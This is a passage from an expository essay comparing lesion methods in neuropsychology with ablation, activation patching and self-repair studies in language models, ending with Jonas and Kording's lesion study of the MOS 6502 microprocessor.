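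### Patients who are exceptions by chance

The averages also hide variation. Plaut found that lesions of equal size could have quite different effects, which is a problem for studies of single patients. As Malharin and colleagues describe the results, random damage to either pathway occasionally produced the opposite of the usual deficit. Two patients with damage to the same pathway could therefore show a double dissociation.

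Malharin and colleagues looked for this effect in a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, to give 100 simulated patients. When they removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from letters to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among meaning units, the networks almost always did worse on concrete words.

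These results are weaker evidence than Plaut's. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as having a selective deficit if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. They also measured error as the distance between the correct pattern of features and the one the network produced. Losing half its features gives a 16-feature word an error of √8 (about 2.8), but a four-feature word an error of √2 (about 1.4). Concrete words have more features, so they can look more impaired even when they have lost the same share of their features.

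Bullinaria raises a different objection to small networks. In work with Chater, he found that double dissociations from damage to a fully distributed network disappeared as the network grew. In larger networks, easier items, such as words with regular pronunciations, survived more damage. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single connection often contributed more to an output than the sum of all the contributions, so losing it could change the output wildly. With 100 hidden units, this was rare. The layers of intermediate and clean-up units that Plaut and Shallice damaged had only 10 units each, so some of the variation between lesions may be due to their small size. The average difference between pathways is harder to explain by size, because it appeared over many lesions and a second network with a different design gave similar results.

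Even in a large system, chance can produce convincing pairs of patients if researchers search for them. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network are just the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose brain damage impairs two abilities equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would score more than 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 would show the reverse. If a journal published only the most striking cases, it would report many double dissociations.

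The obvious remedy is to report the other 954 patients as well. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, recommend giving the same tests to a series of patients, so researchers can check whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between patients and whether severity explains it. Their example is people with Broca's aphasia who are better at the past tense of irregular verbs than of regular ones. Bird and colleagues screened 50 people with this kind of aphasia, and only 10 showed the pattern.

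Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated an earlier simulation of brain damage. Severing connections impaired the naming of all kinds of things, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts. When they trained the same network on a different set of items, severing connections impaired the naming of artefacts more. The direction of a dissociation can therefore depend on what the network has learned as well as on how it is built.

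### Real damage spreads and heals

Brain injuries are also much messier than deleted connections. Farah's problem occurs physically when a damaged area stops sending signals to distant areas, which may then work badly even though they look normal on a scan.

The brain changes after an injury, as Jeurissen and colleagues saw when their monkeys' bias faded. Recovery like this makes the damaged part look less important than it was. It can also create a dissociation that the injury alone did not cause. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and found only a small difference in how badly it read different types of word. After they retrained it, the difference grew into a strong dissociation. Researchers usually test patients after some recovery, so the pattern they see may reflect what the patients relearned as well as what the injury destroyed.

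Strokes cause a further problem because their damage follows the blood vessels. Suppose damage to either of two areas, P or Q, causes a symptom. Strokes in one artery damage P and a neighbouring area R, and strokes in another damage Q and R. Out of 100 patients, 20 have the first kind of stroke, 20 have the second and 60 have strokes elsewhere. All 40 patients with the symptom have damage to R, but only 20 have damage to P and 20 to Q. A researcher who tests one area at a time will conclude that the symptom comes from R, which has nothing to do with it. Testing more patients with the same kinds of stroke would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

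*Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) tested for this kind of bias using brain scans from 581 people with recent strokes. It found that the usual method, which tests each small piece of the brain separately, systematically shifts the apparent location of a function away from the true one. The size of the shift depends on the true location, so nobody can simply correct old maps. Methods that analyse the whole pattern of damage at once did much better, though no method can separate two areas that every stroke damages together.

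Experimenters who silence part of an animal's brain avoid damage shaped by blood vessels and much of the recovery, but they may overestimate what that part does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent damage. Briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a learned pattern of movements, and briefly silencing a song-related area in songbirds disrupted their song. Yet animals with permanent damage to these areas recover the same skills without retraining. In the songbirds, the researchers traced this difference to another area further along the pathway, which the birds need in order to sing. Sudden silencing disturbed that area, but after permanent damage it returned to normal within two days.

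So a permanent lesion can make an area look less important than it is, because the brain adapts. Sudden silencing can have the opposite effect, because other areas have not yet adapted. Some of the loss that Katz and colleagues found after silencing area MT could therefore have come from disturbance in other areas. The face-patch result is harder to explain this way, because the disturbance would have had to affect performance with faces but not with other objects.

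### Parts that can replace each other

Many lesions have little effect because another part can do the same job. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, whereas the same total amount of damage spread across both sides can be catastrophic. They found the same difference in artificial networks. If H.M.'s surgeon had operated on only one side, his memory loss might have been far milder, and the hippocampus would have looked much less important.

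One way to give each part some credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Imagine adding the parts of a system one at a time, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it joins. With two parts, A and B, it is

value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

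where v is performance when only the parts in brackets are working. Suppose performance is 1 when both parts work and 0 when neither does. If either part is enough, v(A) and v(B) are both 1, so the value of A is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1), or one half. If the system needs both, v(A) and v(B) are both 0, so the value is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is also one half.

| System | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
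|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each part does half the work | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

In the first system, single lesions make both parts look useless, while in the second they make each part look responsible for everything. Shapley values avoid both mistakes because they always add up to the system's total performance, but they are identical for three systems that work in different ways. The difference would matter to a doctor, because losing A is harmless in the first system and disastrous in the second.

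Researchers can tell the systems apart by comparing the double lesion with the single ones. If losing both parts reduces performance by more than the two separate reductions added together, the parts can replace each other to some extent. If it reduces performance by less, each part relies on the other. Researchers should therefore report these reductions alongside any Shapley values.

The Shapley value of a part also depends on what else is in the system. If either of two parts is enough for a task, each has a value of one half. Adding a third part that is also enough lowers each value to one third, although the original two haven't changed. The calculation also needs a lot of data, because twenty parts have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Strokes and surgery produce only a few of these in patients, but in an artificial network researchers can at least test a large random sample.

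### The dispute over lesion network mapping

If a function needs every part of a brain network, damage to any part should produce the same symptom. Aaron Boes and colleagues used this idea in 2015 to develop lesion network mapping. They start with patients who have the same symptom but damage in different places. For each patient, they look up the damaged location in a reference map of a healthy brain to find the areas whose activity normally rises and falls with activity there. The areas connected to most of the patients' lesions form the network for that symptom.

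In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published an analysis that challenges the method. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, van den Heuvel had noticed that the published map for psychosis looked much like the ones for addiction and depression, then found nearly the same map for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Random lesions also produced essentially the same map. More than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on the method.

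VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) attributes the similarity to repeated sampling from the same reference map. In a simplified version of the method, the score of area j is

score of j = (C₁ⱼ + C₂ⱼ + … + Cₙⱼ) / n

where Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between patient i's damaged location and area j in the healthy map. If the lesions are scattered widely, this average approaches the strength of j's connections to the brain as a whole. It is then a fact about healthy brains, and adding more patients makes the disease matter less.

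For example, suppose a hub area is connected to 80 per cent of the brain and a visual area to 20 per cent. Forty patients share a visual symptom. The hub is connected to 32 of their lesions, as expected by chance. The visual area is connected to 24, compared with the eight expected by chance. If researchers keep every area connected to at least 75 per cent of the lesions, they will report the hub and miss the visual area.

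Defenders of the method say they already knew about this problem and correct for it. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their data after the criticism and found that their results remained specific to each condition. They rely on specificity tests, which compare the lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause others. In the example above, such a test would exclude the hub, because it is connected to about 80 per cent of the lesions in both groups. Siddiqi objects that van den Heuvel's team did not apply these tests. Van den Heuvel doubts that any further test can fix a method that draws every network from a single map. Fox concedes that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis.

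Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tested the method against a null model, a simulation of what chance alone would produce. They moved each patient's lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' size, shape and amount of overlap. An area counted only if it was connected to more of the real lesions than expected from the random ones. With this correction, the method linked 40 lesions that impair vision to the visual cortex, 43 that cause amnesia to areas including the hippocampus, and 20 that cause stuttering to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. It found no significant areas for migraine, a random mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or artificial lesions.

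This is good evidence that the method can find something specific, and a sound test should find nothing for random lesions, as this one did. It doesn't validate the published maps that lacked such a test. The migraine map may have disappeared because it was never real, or because 11 lesions were too few to detect anything. The visual result is reassuring but unsurprising, since doctors have long known that damage to the visual cortex impairs vision.

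The null model also tests only whether a pattern could be due to chance. It relies on connections measured in healthy people, so it can't show how a particular patient's brain changed after the injury. A 2020 study found that lesion network mapping could not predict behavioural problems after a stroke. Several teams have tested the maps more directly by stimulating the networks identified in them to see whether symptoms improve, and the results so far are mixed.

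## What can be inferred about an artificial network from removing a part?

A researcher can remove exactly the chosen part of an artificial network, which avoids most of the imprecision of stroke damage. But the later layers still require an input in place of the missing part's output, so the researcher has to supply a value, and the result can depend heavily on which value they choose.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

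Suppose a language model is choosing between "is" and "are". One unit's activation is 11 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular. A later unit subtracts 10 from this activation and adds the evidence from other units. If the total is positive, the model writes "are". For "The keys on the table", the other units contribute 3, so the total is (11 − 10) + 3, or 4.

In zero ablation, the researcher runs the model on this sentence but replaces the unit's activation with 0 before the later layers run. In mean ablation, the replacement is the unit's average activation over many sentences, which is 10 if singular and plural subjects are equally common. In resample ablation, the replacement is the unit's activation from a different sentence. Researchers usually repeat this with several other sentences, because one replacement may happen to be the right value.

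| Method | Activation inserted | Later unit's total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 11 | 4 | are |
| Zero | 0 | −7 | is |
| Mean | 10 | 3 | are |
| Resample, from a singular sentence | 9 | 2 | are |

The other evidence is enough for the model to choose the right verb without this unit. Zero ablation still makes the unit look essential, because an activation of 0 is far below anything the unit normally produces. It pushes the total much further towards "is" than a real singular subject would.

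Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If a is the unit's activation for the current sentence, a′ is its activation for a matching sentence with the opposite answer, and m is halfway between them, the dose of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes its information about the answer, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 and zero ablation has a dose of −10. The −10 depends only on where the unit's activations lie. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the dose from zero ablation also varied between sentence pairs, and mean ablation was neutral on average but not for every pair.

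Zero ablation can also distort the results through normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed an attention head from the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head had contributed most to the correct prediction. The stream shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens after resample ablation, on 99 per cent after mean ablation and on all of them after zero ablation. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token, although the head's own contribution had been positive. Replacing a part's output with an unusual value can therefore hide the part's importance as well as exaggerate it.

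Mean ablation and resample ablation are safer but imperfect. In the example, the mean is 10, a value the unit never produces. Resampling can combine a singular signal from one sentence with plural signals from another.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used on their counting network, replaces a part's activation with its activation on an input that differs only in the respect of interest. Researchers can run the model on "The keys on the table" and insert a part's activation from "The key on the table". If the model switches from "are" to "is", it needed the part's original activation to answer "are". They can also do the reverse, inserting the activation from the plural sentence into the run on the singular one. If the model now writes "are", that activation was sufficient to change the answer.

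A part can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two parts both signal that the subject is plural:

| System | One singular activation inserted into the plural run | One plural activation inserted into the singular run |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough for "are" | Still "are" | Changes to "are" |
| Both signals are needed for "are" | Changes to "is" | Still "is" |

Only removing signals will miss both parts of the first system, and only restoring them will miss both parts of the second. Patching in both directions can therefore tell apart two systems whose parts have the same Shapley values. However, a part that is "sufficient" in this sense doesn't produce the answer on its own, because the rest of the model is intact and has just processed a nearly identical sentence.

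### Later layers that make up for the loss

Even with a sensible replacement value, removing a part often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in the language model Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring answer. They then resample-ablated the layer, let the later layers recompute their outputs, and measured the total change in that score.

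When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from a network, the score of the leading answer fell, for most layers, by less than the layer's direct effect. It should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers relied on the missing one. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Researchers now call this self-repair.

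An earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

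If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In the experiments, repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score was higher after the removal than before.

Part of this compensation came from normalisation alone. Suppose the correct token's score is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that normalisation scales everything else up by 2 per cent, the score becomes 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that this effect made up for about 30 per cent of a head's contribution.

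Another share of the repair came from neurons that normally oppose the head. If an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early component also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3, so the later component seems to have repaired the other 0.7.

### Is anything being repaired?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this second mechanism explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, rather than only deleting them, and measured how much later components contributed to the answer at each step.

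If a backup component switched on when the core signal disappeared, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise. Between the normal activation and the one for the opposite answer, the contributions instead followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = baseline + γλ

Here γ is a fixed number for each component. With a baseline of 0 and a γ of −0.7, a component contributes −0.7 at the normal dose and 0 when the core signal is gone, as in the subtraction example. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of their variation, depending on the model.

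This is good evidence that many apparent backups are already active in the intact model, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. The researchers selected components whose weights favoured or opposed words related to truth and falsity, and they tested one kind of question. In GPT-2 Small, on a different task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. In the four larger models, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked, so the mix of mechanisms probably depends on the model and the task.

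The amount of repair can also depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They removed heads that copy the correct name from earlier in the sentence. Other heads normally hold the favoured name's score down, and these released some of that suppression. The researchers then accounted for the whole result:

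loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalisation

The figures show how much the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell when a similar contribution was removed from each of six models trained on the same text.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 |
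| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly increased the correct name's lead. Judged by an ordinary ablation, the removed heads would have seemed to do nothing useful. When the researchers held the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs, the removal reduced the lead in the smallest model by 0.73, close to the removed heads' full contribution.

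One reason for the difference is that the smallest model had more suppression to release, about 25 per cent of the correct name's normal lead, compared with 5 per cent in the largest. The largest model's backup heads still helped, since its loss rose by about 0.3 when the researchers stopped them from responding. The trend comes from one narrow task, although Gupta and colleagues found a similar one in a second family of models. At least for this task, ablation understates a part's importance more in small models than in large ones.

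### Self-repair and recovery from brain damage

Recovery in a brain and self-repair in a language model can both make a damaged part look unimportant. The brain takes time to compensate, as it did in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys, whereas the model's later layers compensate within the same forward pass, the single calculation that produces the next token. The model's weights don't change, so repeating the run doesn't change the response.

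The effect of removing part of an artificial network on the parts that remain most closely resembles the immediate change in the activity of undamaged brain areas after a lesion, which was Farah's main concern. Recovery from brain damage is most like training the network further after the damage, as in Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's reading model.

McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that training should produce backups for damage that a model never suffers in use. They wondered whether training itself occasionally breaks parts of the network. Self-repair is less puzzling if it mostly happens because components that were already opposing the removed part stop doing so, since those components do something in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this suppression corrects earlier layers that favour an answer too strongly.

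Researchers can also separate a part's contribution from the later components' response to its loss by holding those components at their normal activations, which nobody can do throughout a brain. If a head contributes 0.5 to the output but removing it lowers the output by 0.2, researchers need the 0.5 to explain the intact model and the 0.2 to predict the effect of deleting the head to save computation.

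### Can a language model have aphasia?

In 2026, several teams applied the neuropsychologists' method more literally, damaging language models to see whether the models would develop something like aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

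In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary (dense) model, OLMo, with a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the components by how much they contributed to this learning. They then damaged the highest-ranked components in the original models, up to about 2 per cent of the total, by setting their outputs to zero or replacing their weights with random ones. As a control, they damaged equal numbers of randomly chosen components.

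On a text version of a standard clinical test, the targeted lesions caused more systematic, aphasia-like decline than the random ones. The links between components and symptoms were also more localised in the mixture-of-experts model. But components that matter when a model learns to imitate patients may control its style rather than carry out the abilities the patients have lost. A random control shows only that the chosen components matter more than average. The Broca and Wernicke lesions would have to produce a double dissociation to be evidence of separate functions. Wang and colleagues recognise that the localisation might come from the router, because removing an expert directly affects only the tokens sent to it.

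Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader survey in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, making 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix of one layer. The models then answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms. The researchers scored 112,426 answers from the damaged models and 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

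Damage to attention produced at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of answers, and damage to MLP blocks did so in 59.4 per cent. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage affected fluency and the forms of words relatively more. This difference in symptoms appeared in all five models and remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so it wasn't just a difference in severity. But it was small, with a distance of 3.73 percentage points between the two lists of symptom rates, which works out at less than one point for a typical symptom.

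The damaged models differed much more from people than from one another.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding failure | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |

That row partly reflects how the models generated text, because they always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. The combinations of symptoms are harder to explain this way. In a smaller set of texts labelled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Replacing the weights with their averages instead of zero gave similar results, so the strange symptoms don't seem to come only from an extreme replacement value.

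Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, though damage to several layers at once did produce symptoms. The lack of symptoms from single-layer damage need not conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger models repair less. Gupta and colleagues removed a similar contribution from every model, whereas one layer or matrix is usually a smaller share of a larger model.

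### Two syndromes with the same heads

A third study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), looked for lesions that would make a model's output resemble the speech of patients with a particular type of aphasia. Each of the 11 models generated the story of Cinderella and instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on human transcripts estimated whether the output resembled Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, another aphasia, healthy speech or machine gibberish.

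For each target, the search silenced each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how much the resulting text resembled the target. It then silenced progressively more heads together until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, and restored any heads that did not need to be silenced. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts, and the others ended in gibberish. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the answers they checked.

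In 13 cases, the search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same model and task. The median overlap was 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all 13 pairs, the two lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance.

The two functions could still be separate despite this overlap if they share some early steps and then rely on different heads. Silencing only the unshared heads would test that. But the results for single heads show little separation. When silencing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Some of this correlation may come from the classifier, because any damage that lowers the probability of the healthy label leaves more for all the others. The simplest explanation is that the search mostly found heads that matter for telling the story at all.

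The results on new prompts support this reading. The lesions also damaged language there, but the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The search chose among many combinations of heads and had to fit only one text, so its result is like a case that a journal publishes because the patient was the most striking out of a thousand.

Silencing the heads only while the model generated its answer, and not while it processed the prompt, removed the effects of 53 of the 54 lesions. This shows that those effects depended on how the model processed the prompt. But removing a random direction from the activations eliminated nearly as many, mostly by turning the answer into gibberish. Researchers therefore also need to check what replaces a symptom, because an intervention may remove it without restoring normal function.

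Directions worked better than sets of heads. For each syndrome, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on healthy transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to an intact model. They asked experts to label the answers to prompts that had played no part in choosing where and how strongly to add it:

| Direction added | Answers | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
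|---|---|---|---|
| Broca | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke | 77 | 13 | 44 |

The effects go in opposite directions and carry over to new prompts, unlike the effects of the lesions. They show that the model can produce two distinguishable styles, but not that it has two language functions of the kind a patient could lose separately. Similarly, an actor can imitate a limp and a stammer without having a separate body part for each.

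### Language and three kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for separate functions. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

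For each task, the researchers used gradients to estimate each MLP neuron's importance, much as Arora and colleagues did, and kept the top 0.1 per cent. They then gave the model a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with their values from the other problem in the pair. This is resample ablation with a carefully matched replacement, at a dose of about −1. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

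| Neurons taken from | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and by 2.5 points across domains. These results avoid several of the usual problems with double dissociations. Difficulty can't explain them, because accuracy in each domain fell more when its own neurons were removed than when another domain's were, and the intact models did about equally well in all four domains. The researchers also didn't pick out exceptional cases, since they tested all 2,070 combinations of different tasks and found a similar pattern in all six models. Self-repair could hide some sharing between domains, but it would have to be much stronger across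 domains than within them to explain the whole difference.

The neurons' function is less certain. Han and colleagues measured importance at the last token before the answer, so they may have found neurons that help produce a kind of answer, such as a number, and missed some of the earlier reasoning. Tasks in the same domain often share a form of answer, and seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template of two solved examples followed by a question. The researchers did control for similarity of meaning, and they found that the much weaker GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. However, GPT-2 couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, so it may have lacked neurons for producing the right answers as well as neurons for working them out.

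"Language" may also be too broad a name for one of the domains. Five of its eight tasks test grammatical agreement, such as "the actress stands" and "the actresses stand", and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of an invented word. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found evidence that agreement is a special case. In seven models, they identified the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished correct from incorrect sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Different categories of agreement shared between 15 and 23 per cent of these units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other kinds of grammar. Within some other categories, such as quantifiers, even the phenomena grouped together shared hardly any units.

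Silencing the units linked to a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new examples of it by an average of 7.6 points, ranging from 0.8 in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Silencing random units lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. The "units" were coordinates of the residual stream, which have no built-in meaning. Two kinds of agreement that use the same direction would tend to share its largest coordinates, so the overlap is evidence that they share something, but not that the model has neurons dedicated to agreement. A stronger test would be to silence the units for one kind of agreement and measure the effect on another, as Han and colleagues did between tasks.

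The conclusion that best survives the objections to double dissociation is therefore that some small sets of neurons matter much more for one group of tasks than for others. Roll and colleagues' small difference between attention and MLP damage can't show this much, but the conclusion still isn't evidence of fully separate modules. Any two tasks in different domains shared about 6 per cent of their top neurons on average, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Plaut's reading network also showed that damage to two pathways can have opposite effects when both tasks use both pathways. To find out whether the neurons are specific to a kind of reasoning or a kind of answer, researchers could use physical questions with numerical answers and arithmetic questions with answers such as "even" or "odd". If silencing the arithmetic neurons harmed the physical questions more than the arithmetic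 ones, the neurons would be specific to numerical answers.

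## What did applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor show?

When researchers silence some neurons in a language model and its arithmetic gets worse, they can't look up whether those neurons really do arithmetic. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. One way to check the methods is to try them on a machine people already understand and see whether they lead to the right explanation.

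In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to the antenna, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then finds a graphite part that also seems essential, and shows that a radio can play without the antenna. Some radios need one part and some need the other. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio uses.

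These findings are all true and would help the biologists replace a visibly burnt-out part, but not if several parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part has the same appearance and connections as a well-tuned one. Lazebnik thought engineers do better because they have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the important values of every part, and any trained engineer can recognise an amplifier in it.

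In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) tells a similar story about brain research. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, picks out the few that have trouble only with video, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She is right that the card is necessary, but she still doesn't know how a computer produces a picture.

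In both stories the writer decided what the researchers would find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did the experiment.

### A chip with a known explanation

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers had already dissolved the casing of real chips in hot acid, photographed the circuits and worked out how 3,510 transistors were connected. A transistor is an electronic switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current can flow between the other two. (The count excludes 1,018 simpler transistors that only hold wires at a high voltage.) Programmers used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

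The chip's three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

A correct explanation of the chip has several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a part called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these signals connect the registers, small stores that hold the numbers, to an arithmetic unit. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the processor fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of these parts is specific to Donkey Kong, which is a list of instructions in memory, and the same chip can run other lists.

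Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by how they were connected. One type stored values in step with the chip's clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. But all 3,510 transistors are physically the same, so these "cell types" differ only in their position in the circuit. Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive, which is a little harsh, since knowing a transistor's position is useful. Still, the types don't reveal that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out, and no current algorithm can derive that kind of description from a wiring diagram.

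### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and started each game. If the chip failed to draw the first frame, they counted the game as lost.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

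The chip has no parts for particular games, even though disabling one transistor can stop only Donkey Kong and disabling another can stop only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. A neuroscientist who found 186 cells that were each essential for a single behaviour might well conclude that each cell was specialised for its behaviour, but the same conclusion about the transistors would be false.

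Binary addition shows how such a result can arise. To add 7 and 1, the chip adds 0111 and 0001, carrying a 1 from column to column until it reaches the leftmost, which gives 1000, or 8. Suppose a lesion blocks the last of these carries. The chip now gets 0 for 7 + 1, but it still gets 5 for 4 + 1, which needs no carry. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry while starting up, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong. But the transistor helps carry a digit, so any other program that needed the same carry would fail too.

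Three games are also too few to show that a transistor is specific to one game. If a transistor is necessary for a random 30 per cent of all possible games, the chance that disabling it stops exactly one of the three is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44 per cent. Testing a concept cell with only a hundred pictures is misleading for the same reason.

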